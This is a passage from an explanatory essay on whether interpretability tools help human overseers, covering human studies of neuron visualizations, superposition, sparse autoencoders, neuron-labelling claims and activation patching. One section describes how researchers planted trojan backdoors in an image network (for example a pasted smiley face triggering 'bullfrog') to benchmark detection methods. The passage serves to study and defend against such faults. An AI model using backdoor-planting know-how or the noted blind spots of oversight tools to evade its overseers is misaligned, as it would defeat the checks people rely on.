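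The harder questions might have been unfair if the most extreme photographs formed a separate group with a subject of their own. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such a group in the activations and found only a single peak that tapered off smoothly. That is some reassurance, but a neuron that responded to two unrelated things over the same range of activations would produce an equally smooth curve. The neurons that people interpreted well in the easy test were not reliably the ones they interpreted well in the harder test, so a high score on extreme photographs is a poor guide to how well someone understands a neuron.

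The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000, and its successors are larger. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried replacing the participants with a program that measures how similar each of the two new photographs looks to each of the nine strongly activating references, and chooses the photograph with the closest match. For neurons in the early layers of one network, its choices agreed fairly well with people's, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The agreement was weaker for later layers.

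Klindt and colleagues wanted to save money, but their result also raises a question about what the original test measures. The program uses no information about the network whose neurons are being tested. If it can match people's choices by comparing surface appearance, people may be doing the same, at least for the early layers. Someone could then get many of these questions right and still be unable to explain what the neuron responds to.

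### Finding faults that researchers had planted

An overseer needs to know whether the network will do something bad and what will trigger it, and rarely needs to predict one neuron's behaviour. To test whether pictures help with the first task, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in an image network, so that they knew the right answers (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*).

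Such a fault is called a trojan: a particular trigger makes the network give a particular wrong answer. For one trojan, the researchers pasted a smiley face into a few training photographs, labelled them "bullfrog", and trained the network further. Adding the smiley to a photograph of anything else then usually made the network answer "bullfrog". Of the 12 trojans they planted, four were triggered by a small pasted patch, four by a visual style, such as a photograph redrawn in the style of jaguar fur, and four by an ordinary object. A fork, for example, made the network answer "cicada" in about 31% of cases. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an overseer who looked only at its overall score would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

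The researchers then used nine methods to generate pictures intended to reveal the triggers. A thousand people took part in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. Combining all the methods gave slightly but not significantly better results. None of the methods helped people find the style trojans.

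The 2017 method of Olah and colleagues was among the least successful, probably because the network had learned "cicada" from many photographs of cicadas. A picture that strongly activates the "cicada" output is therefore likely to look like a cicada, and the fork may never appear. Three of the four best methods instead search for a patch that makes the network label a photograph of another object "cicada" when pasted into it. That is much closer to what an overseer wants to know. The fourth did picture the output neuron, but it used another small network to draw the picture, so how the picture is drawn also matters.

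Casper and colleagues also visualised ten internal neurons that strongly influenced the wrong answer. This worked less well than visualising the output neuron. They suspect that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons add distracting details.

In 2024 the benchmark became a public competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one team beat the 49% record by training an image generator to make deceptive patches. Together, the two studies found methods that helped people identify every patch and every object, but the style trojans remained hard to identify.

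The competition included four more trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The five teams could use any means to guess them. Two teams found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. The record-breaking team was one of the two that found all four. The other used TextCAVs, which produces words instead of pictures by measuring how sensitive the network's answer is to concepts such as "carrot".

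These results are better than those from the tests on single neurons, but the people involved had a great deal of help. They knew the network had a fault and which wrong answer it produced, and survey participants also had a list of eight possible triggers. The record-breaking method and the automated version of TextCAVs compare the faulty network with one that has no planted faults, which an overseer usually doesn't have. Casper and colleagues add that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find.

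A method that scores below 50% may still be useful. Participants had to give one answer and could not check it, but an engineer who thought the trigger might be a fork could paste forks into a hundred photographs and find out within minutes whether she was right. If checking is that quick, a method that suggests the right trigger to her half the time could be very valuable. It would be much less valuable for a trigger that never occurs to her, as seems to happen with styles.

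### Noticing a fault without a warning

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed some of this help in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They studied spurious cues, which correlate with the right answer in the training images but have nothing to do with the subject, like the snow behind the wolves. Their examples included a hospital's tag on X-rays, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background.

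Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, assessed classifiers of dog breeds. Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a spurious cue. The researchers told one group that such cues might be present and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the classifier's answers, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a saliency map that averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the image
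- TCAV, which scores how much the answer depends on concepts that somebody has named in advance
- a ranking of the training images that most influenced the answer

They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
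|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject a faulty classifier, and only when they had been looking for a spurious cue. A rating of 3 is neither a recommendation nor a rejection, so an organisation might well go ahead with a classifier that received it.

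The median ratings favour the explanations slightly more than this conclusion does. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median rating one point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. This comparison, which was missing from Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with the snow classifier, suggests that the two displays gave people some ability to tell good classifiers from bad ones. However, a one-point difference between medians on a five-point scale is a crude measure. People who saw the ranked training images gave both classifiers a median rating of 3, so that display may only have made them more cautious.

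TCAV has an advantage after a warning because someone has to name a concept before TCAV can score it. An overseer who suspects the hospital tag can test it as a concept and get a useful result. If she has never thought of the tag, her list will probably contain only medical concepts, and nothing will look wrong.

Saliency maps have a related weakness, since they can mark only what appears in the photograph. If all ten photographs in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment had shown animals on grass, the explanations could not have marked snow. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps often marked a tag when the classifier was ignoring it, so an overseer who knows what to look for may raise a false alarm.

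Specialists may have the same trouble in their own field. In a 2023 randomised study in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased diagnostic models, some with heat maps and some without. These models made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the heat maps did not clearly prevent this.

### Why a plausible picture can raise confidence without accuracy

A larger experiment found that people could be quite confident in judgements that were hardly better than guesses. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 online workers to look at images with heat maps and judge whether a network's answer was correct. Each person judged 16 images with maps from one of three methods: LIME, Grad-CAM or LRP. More than half the participants described their experience with explanations of AI as intermediate or advanced.

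Participants were right 51.4% of the time, and their average confidence was 73%. They gave one of the two possible answers almost as often when it was wrong (about 67% of cases) as when it was right (about 70%). The experiment shows that people looking at heat maps may have little idea how badly they are doing. It had no group without heat maps, so it can't show that the maps made people more confident.

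A map could raise a person's confidence in a network more than is justified. Suppose a network correctly names the animal in 70 out of 100 photographs, and the map marks the animal for 63 of the 70 correct answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. This can happen because a network can use the right part of the photograph and still get the animal's name wrong. Of the 87 photographs in which the map marks the animal, the network is right about 63, or 72%. A person who knew how often the network was right should therefore raise her confidence from 70% to 72%. But a map that marks the animal looks like evidence of sound reasoning, so she may well raise it to 90%.

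The other 13 maps mark something else, and the network is right on 7 of those photographs, or 54%. In this example, the overseer learns much more from a strange map than from a sensible one. That may be why Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation of the husky in snow was so effective, since people saw something they would not have expected from a classifier that worked properly.

Ease of reading can also affect confidence without affecting accuracy. In Labarta and colleagues' experiment, the 78 participants who reported impaired vision, most often colour blindness, were less confident than the others and found the maps harder work, but they were no less accurate. A colour scheme designed for colour-blind people did not reduce the difference in confidence. Making the maps easier to read might therefore make people more confident without helping them to judge the network. However, in Borowski and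 colleagues' experiment, participants were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with artificial pictures.

The problem becomes more serious when a program designs explanations to make sense to people. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains an image classifier's answers with line drawings instead of saliency maps. People interpreted the drawings of facial expressions more quickly than saliency maps, and drawings of skin lesions helped lay people diagnose them. To make a drawing, the program chooses lines from the parts of the image that matter for certain concepts, then adjusts them so that the drawing resembles both the photograph and the network's answer.

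If such a program explained why a classifier had called a husky a wolf, the second adjustment would make the drawing look more like a wolf. The user would quickly understand the classifier's answer, but might find it more convincing than it deserved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method rationalises the answer and goes beyond the original network's computation. An overseer looking for mistakes needs to know whether people catch more wrong answers when they have the drawings. Showing that people can work out the network's answer from a drawing doesn't establish this, because the program made the drawing resemble that answer.

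### Who and what the experiments leave out

Most participants were online workers who spent a few seconds or minutes on each question. An engineer who has studied one network for a year might see much more in the same pictures. A little evidence suggests that the difference isn't large. Borowski and colleagues found no advantage for people who knew convolutional networks, and the researchers who took their own test in 2021 scored only a few points higher than the online workers. But those experts also had to answer from a fixed display, so they couldn't ask for more examples, change the photograph, follow a connection to another neuron, or return the next day with a better idea. The studies therefore measure what people learn from a page of pictures more than what a skilled investigator could learn with a full set of tools.

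The tests also concentrate on single neurons in image networks, many of them designs from the 2010s. If networks spread what they represent over many neurons, people might do badly with pictures of single neurons but much better with pictures of something else. We also can't tell from these results how people would do with newer methods of making pictures, such as VITAL or EnergyDPS.

The largest gap is in language models, where few controlled experiments seem to have asked people to use a display of a model's internals and then answer questions with known answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in the sentences that activated BERT's neurons, but did not ask them to predict anything. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested only written explanations. Expert teams have audited language models with tools for inspecting their internals, but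 the success of an audit depends on much more than how well a person reads a display.

Researchers increasingly ask another AI model to read the display, as Gu and colleagues did with GPT-5.6-Terra. This is much cheaper than recruiting people and can cover thousands of features. But a model may score higher or lower than a person would. When Casper and colleagues gave their pictures of trojans to CLIP, a network that matches images with text, it identified fewer triggers than people did. Current models are far more capable than CLIP and might identify more than people do. In that case, a high score would show that the display contains the information, but not that a human overseer could find it.

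## Does each neuron stand for one concept?

In most of these experiments, people answered questions about one neuron at a time. If every neuron responded to one kind of thing, an engineer could label each neuron once and then read a network's activations almost like a list of words. The best-known reason to doubt that this would work comes from a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet).

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that many neurons look mysterious at first but usually turn out to have a simple explanation. It calls the others polysemantic, because each responds to several things that appear unrelated. One of them, neuron 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

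A neuron that responds to more than one concept is a problem for an overseer. Suppose a neuron in the wolf classifier responded to both snow and fences. Its activation would be high for a wolf behind a fence and for a husky in snow, and she couldn't tell from the number whether the fence or the snow had caused it.

### Three features in two neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is the superposition hypothesis. Photographs contain far more features worth detecting than a network has neurons, so the network may store the extra features by making unrelated ones share neurons. Researchers at Anthropic studied how this could happen in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks. According to their research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, people can fully understand where polysemantic neurons come from in these networks.

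Suppose two neurons have to store three features, and their activations can be negative. Each feature could have its own pair of activations:

| Feature in the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Snow | −1 | 0 |

To check for a cat face, a neuron in the next layer multiplies the two activations by the cat face's own pair of numbers and adds the results. For a photograph containing only a cat face, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. Checking the same photograph for a car front or for snow gives about −0.5, which the next layer replaces with zero. The next layer can therefore distinguish all three features, although a person looking at neuron 1 alone would see it respond equally to cat faces and car fronts.

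The arrangement fails when features appear together. A photograph with a cat face and a car front produces activations of 1 and 0, and the next layer registers both features at half strength. When all three features are present, the activations cancel out and the next layer registers nothing. But if each feature appears in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about three photographs in 10,000, so the network's performance suffers little. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version with five concepts in two neurons, where a network that registers "dog" and "heart" at once might misclassify the combination as "apple".

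If this hypothesis is right, the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. In that case, studying the top examples for longer wouldn't reveal a common property.

### Untangling neurons with a second network

Sparse autoencoders were a response to this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a list of activations, a, from the first and tries to rebuild it from a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length 1. It gives every direction a strength f, which can't be negative, and its training minimises

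‖a − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second, weighted by λ, favours explanations that use few directions. For the cat face above, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder using only the two neurons' own directions would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, totalling 1.37. With the cat-face direction in its list, it needs only a single strength of 1, so training favours that direction. People then look at the examples that activate each direction, as they once did for neurons.

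In 2023 Anthropic tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, one of the resulting features represented "God". Anthropic wrote in *decomposing language models into understandable components* that uninterpretable neurons had been a serious roadblock and that it hoped features would offer a way past it. Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) reported extracting good features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in use.

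An overseer who reads these features is studying the second network's approximation of the first. The approximation has some error, and the features it contains depend on researchers' choices, such as how many to allow and the value of λ. With room for more directions, the autoencoder might have split cat faces into tabbies and Siamese.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) tested how researchers judge the features, using a check much like the one Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. The team trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on ones with random weights. Common quality scores, including scores for how well an AI model could describe the features, barely differed between the two.

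Even with random weights, a network's activations depend on the words it receives. Such a network can therefore have a feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday", which would be easy to describe accurately. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but a good score is not evidence that a feature has anything to do with what the model learned.

Another response was to build networks whose neurons are easier to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction. The fractions add up to 1, and larger inputs get much larger fractions. Two neurons with inputs of 3 and 1, for example, end up at about 2.6 and 0.1. This puts a network at a disadvantage if it spreads a feature over several neurons. Researchers could describe many more neurons in models built this way, but the descriptions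 were less accurate for later layers, and few language models use SoLU.

### A new label for the same images

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car neuron (4e:55) famous, withdrew his interpretation of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the AI startup Goodfire, he argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. He had seen the images that activate the neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single feature they might share, and he decided it was a V shape.

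One neuron responds both to cat faces, which taper towards the chin, and to the fronts of cars, which taper when seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

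The network and the images were the same as in 2020. A neuron counts as polysemantic if its top examples appear unrelated, and that depends on which concepts occur to the person looking at them. Olah and Cammarata were sorting the images by the objects in them, and cats and cars have little in common as objects. Cammarata now suspects that calling a neuron polysemantic is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

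Experts missed a V shape for six years, so an overseer shouldn't conclude from a confusing page of images that the neuron has no consistent role. She also shouldn't accept a label just because it makes the page less confusing. People are good at finding similarities between any two things, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' participants found patterns in most of the sentence sets that activated random mixtures of neurons.

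The new label is useful because it makes different predictions, which people can test. If the neuron detects cats and cars, it should respond to a van with a flat front and ignore a paper aeroplane, but if it detects V shapes, it should do the reverse. The pool table and the bullet train support the V-shape label. Even so, HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally sharp V drawn on paper, "V shape" is also an incomplete label.

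Cammarata's case against superposition also covers a car feature described in *Zoom In*. The feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

Cammarata's experiments with retrained networks are better evidence. Superposition predicts that in a network with fewer neurons, each neuron should respond to more unrelated things. He trained an improved InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300, and found that the smaller versions instead had broader neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. Improving the architecture also made a large difference. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He reports that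 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in the improved network, which had the same size and training data. These figures depend on someone's judgement of what counts as easy, and they come from an image network much smaller than today's language models.

### What the 90% counts

Based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

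In many current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums, g and u. Its activation is close to g times u when g is clearly positive, and close to zero when g is clearly negative. So g acts as a gate, and u can make the activation positive or negative. Each sign of the activation is called a pole, and each pole can have its own role. If 90% of poles have one main role and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main role at each pole, and even in those neurons the two roles may differ.

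Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In another model he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses produced words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

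His essay appeared to report enormous progress, because an OpenAI project that he had started in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons. Mowshowitz warned that 1.7% and 90% are not like for like. The models are different, and so are the things that researchers counted:

| Result | Model | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 neurons (2023) | GPT-2 | Neurons with explanations that correlated at 0.8 or more with their real activations |
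| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that passed the OpenAI project's most generous measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job |
| About 97% (2026) | Small sets that Cammarata examined more closely | Cases that are not arbitrary mixtures, considering strong activations only |

The GPT-2 XL figures, which Hindustan Times reports, at least concern the same model. With a random sample of 500, chance would shift the result by only about four percentage points either way. But much of the difference may come from the measure used. About 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons met the correlation threshold in 2023, or about a third of one percent, which is well below even the 1.7%.

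A neuron can easily have one main job and still fail a correlation test. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages. Suppose that, in a 1,000-word text, such a neuron's activation is 10 on five words about the *Titanic*, 2 on a hundred words about other voyages, and 0 on the rest. An explanation that predicts a response only to the *Titanic* has a correlation of about 0.76 with the real activations. The explanation fails the 2023 threshold of 0.8, although most people would agree that the neuron has one main job.

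Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the newer standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and several of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic to him. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how weak an activation one considers and what one counts as "one thing". He included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

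Nanda's objection matters because someone can always find a broader label that covers all of a neuron's examples. "Pointed things" covers cats and cars, and "objects with edges" covers nearly everything, but the broader the label, the less an overseer can predict with it. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) call polysemanticity widespread in language models and still find it useful to split a neuron's meaning into parts. Their method groups the inputs that activate a neuron by meaning, then refines the explanation. The result matches the neuron's activations more closely than a single explanation written in one attempt.

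### Predicting a neuron from its description

On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. AI agents experimented on the neurons of another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a description of each. A second AI model, the judge, then had to make predictions from the descriptions. This test answers part of Nanda's objection, because a description that has to predict something can't be too loose.

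The judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a given passage when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, since a random passage is unlikely to mention anything close to the neuron's subject. The description "ships" alone might work well for the *Titanic* neuron, but it would work badly if the other passages were about the *Lusitania*.

Even 95% accuracy can be low for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but will also wrongly pick out 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of its positive answers would be correct.

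In the harder simulation test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced them with word-by-word estimates that an AI model made from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fired strongly, this undid 73% of the damage they considered restorable. For example, if removing a neuron raised the error by 0.10 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.08 of that, the simulated activations would undo about 0.058. The description therefore captures much of what the neuron contributes but misses roughly a quarter, even under these favourable conditions.

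The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is a verbal counterpart of activation maximisation, and it shows that a description can identify something that drives the neuron. As with images, it provides little information about the weaker activations.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They group a neuron's strong activations by how it interacts with other neurons, and call each group a mode. Most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. For an overseer, a short list of modes would be nearly as good as a single meaning, as long as it included the rare ones.

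The choice of text affects which modes researchers find. testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work in a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but recalled that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A mode that appears only in such situations could be missing from the text researchers used. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether these techniques work on models whose architecture is secret.

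### What a neuron adds to the output

The evidence so far mostly concerns what makes a neuron fire. A neuron also has output weights, a fixed list of numbers w that determines its effect on later layers. When its activation is a, it adds a times w to the signal that the layers pass on. Whatever made the neuron fire changes only the size and sign of a, so the neuron always adds a multiple of the same w.

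*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". On a page of top examples, the two questions could look unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

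Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Moving outputs from one layer to another showed that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure describes a single moment in the model's processing, so it does not imply that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The "John" neuron fires on two unrelated subjects, and whether it stands for one concept depends on whether the concept is the name or the person. Someone could use the neuron to predict correctly that the model is about to write "John" in both cases, but not to tell whether the model is processing text about the Bible, because the neuron sometimes fires on a question about stealing passwords instead.

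### A smaller share and a larger number

Strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones, so it matters how much a model relies on the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues measured this by removing weak activations from a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small program called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. In each layer, they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the selected groups and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next, rose by 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2, that increase would lower the typical probability of the right word from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

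Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. This weakens one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder as a second network, which was to describe each input with only a few active parts.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the 92.2% excludes the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting those neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai also suggests that expert neurons may look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly numbers to one group, every neuron in that group will have numbers among its top examples, whatever it does with them. In two other models,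 sorting the tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of group depends less on the token.

The main result in the post, which has not been peer-reviewed, comes from 23 open models of different sizes. For each one, inneratom-ai worked out how many neurons the model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

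Larger models may well have narrower neurons that are easier to label, as Cammarata expects. But even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model were correctly labelled, an overseer who wanted to know why it produced a particular word would need about 400 hours to read all 286,000 labels at five seconds each. She would still have to work out how the neurons had acted together to produce that word.

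## What turns a picture into an explanation of behaviour?

Two networks can contain neurons with the same meanings and still give opposite answers to the same input. Suppose two image networks each have two hidden neurons. In both, h₁ is 1 if the photograph contains stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and h₂ does the same for ears, so pictures of these neurons would be identical. Only the output neurons differ. Network A outputs "yes" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 is positive, which requires both stripes and ears. Network B outputs "yes" when h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is positive, which requires stripes without ears.

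| Photograph | h₁ (stripes) | h₂ (ears) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 0.5, yes | −0.5, no |
| Striped deckchair | 1 | 0 | −0.5, no | 0.5, yes |
| Husky | 0 | 1 | −0.5, no | −1.5, no |
| Empty snowfield | 0 | 0 | −1.5, no | −0.5, no |

The pictures would show an overseer that both networks detect ears, but not that ears count towards "yes" in A and against it in B. She could find out by running the zebra photograph again with h₂ set to 0. A's answer would change from "yes" to "no", and B's from "no" to "yes".

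An explanation of these answers therefore has to include how each neuron connects to the output and affects it, as well as what the neuron responds to. It also has to correctly predict the answers for inputs that nobody used to find it. Suppose the overseer had tried A only on the zebra and the deckchair, and concluded that A answers "yes" whenever it detects ears. This rule fits both answers and the result of setting h₂ to 0, but it wrongly predicts "yes" for the husky.

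### Removing a part

In a large network, thousands of neurons in dozens of layers affect each answer, so nobody can work out the rule behind it by looking at one output neuron. Researchers instead run the network twice, replacing some activations the second time, and compare the outputs. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which removes a part of the network by setting its activation to zero or to its average.

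When researchers test neurons by replacing their values, the result can depend on whether they use zero or other values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows this with Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-0.6B, which answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by the effect of removing them. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions hardly changed the lead, which weakens the case that they store something about capitals.

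This is because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. Their typical activation was 2.53 in size and varied by only about 0.12. They seem to supply a nearly constant value, like the −1.5 in network A. That constant carries no information about stripes or ears, but without it A would answer "yes" to the deckchair and the husky.

Ablation can miss a part that has a backup, just as covering one of two patches of snow in a photograph can fail to reveal that snow matters. Suppose a third network, C, outputs "yes" when h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is positive, so that either stripes or ears are enough. For the zebra, removing either neuron leaves the sum at 0.5 and the output at "yes". Language models have similar backups. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces language models' ability to pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt to groups of attention heads, the parts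 of a model that move information from one word to another. It calls some of these heads readers and others brakes, and no single reader or brake was necessary while the rest of the network was intact.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input, which usually gives a more specific test than zero does. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

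1. In the clean run, the network processes the original input, and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, it processes an altered input that lacks the information of interest.
3. In the patched run, the researchers repeat one of these runs but copy in a chosen activation from the other.

Let the zebra be the clean input and the snowfield the corrupt one. Copying h₂ = 0 from the snowfield run into the zebra run tests whether detecting ears is necessary for "yes". It is necessary in network A, where the sum falls to −0.5, but not in C, where the sum stays positive. Copying h₂ = 1 from the zebra run into the snowfield run tests whether detecting ears is sufficient. It isn't sufficient in A, where the sum is still negative at −0.5, but it is in C, where the sum rises to 0.5 and the answer becomes "yes".

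Cammarata's essay for Goodfire describes a similar intervention on a language model. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

Yavuz tried to produce the same shift by patching three smaller models. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"), copied the activations of 12 selected neurons, and inserted them while the model answered the full question. In Qwen3-1.7B, the answer then began with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 cases, and the other two models gave similar results. Patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer.

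Copying in the 12 neurons' values from an unrelated two-step question also removed about 85–92% of the model's typical lead for the right answer. Part of the effect was therefore just disruption, so it does not establish that the neurons represent "Simba". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough on the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B.

By repeating such tests throughout a network, a program can search for a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. One common program keeps removing the connections that have the least effect on the output. Arora and colleagues use two scores to judge what remains. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, such as the lead of the right answer over a wrong one. Then

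faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing intact).

Here, any part not kept intact has its activations set to their averages. Completeness uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else. Suppose the lead is 5 in the whole model, 1 with nothing intact, 4.2 with only the circuit intact and 1.8 without the circuit. Then faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.2. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

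### Drawing the connections for one prompt

Patching works best when a researcher already suspects particular parts. Attribution graphs are meant to suggest which parts to suspect, by showing how active features led to one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic makes them:

1. Researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of the model's neurons with a small number of active features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a computation instead of rewriting a single list of activations. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features.
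2. They put these features in place of the neurons, which gives a replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, they add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, as "error nodes". They also fix the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words each word draws on. The replacement model's output now matches the original's exactly.
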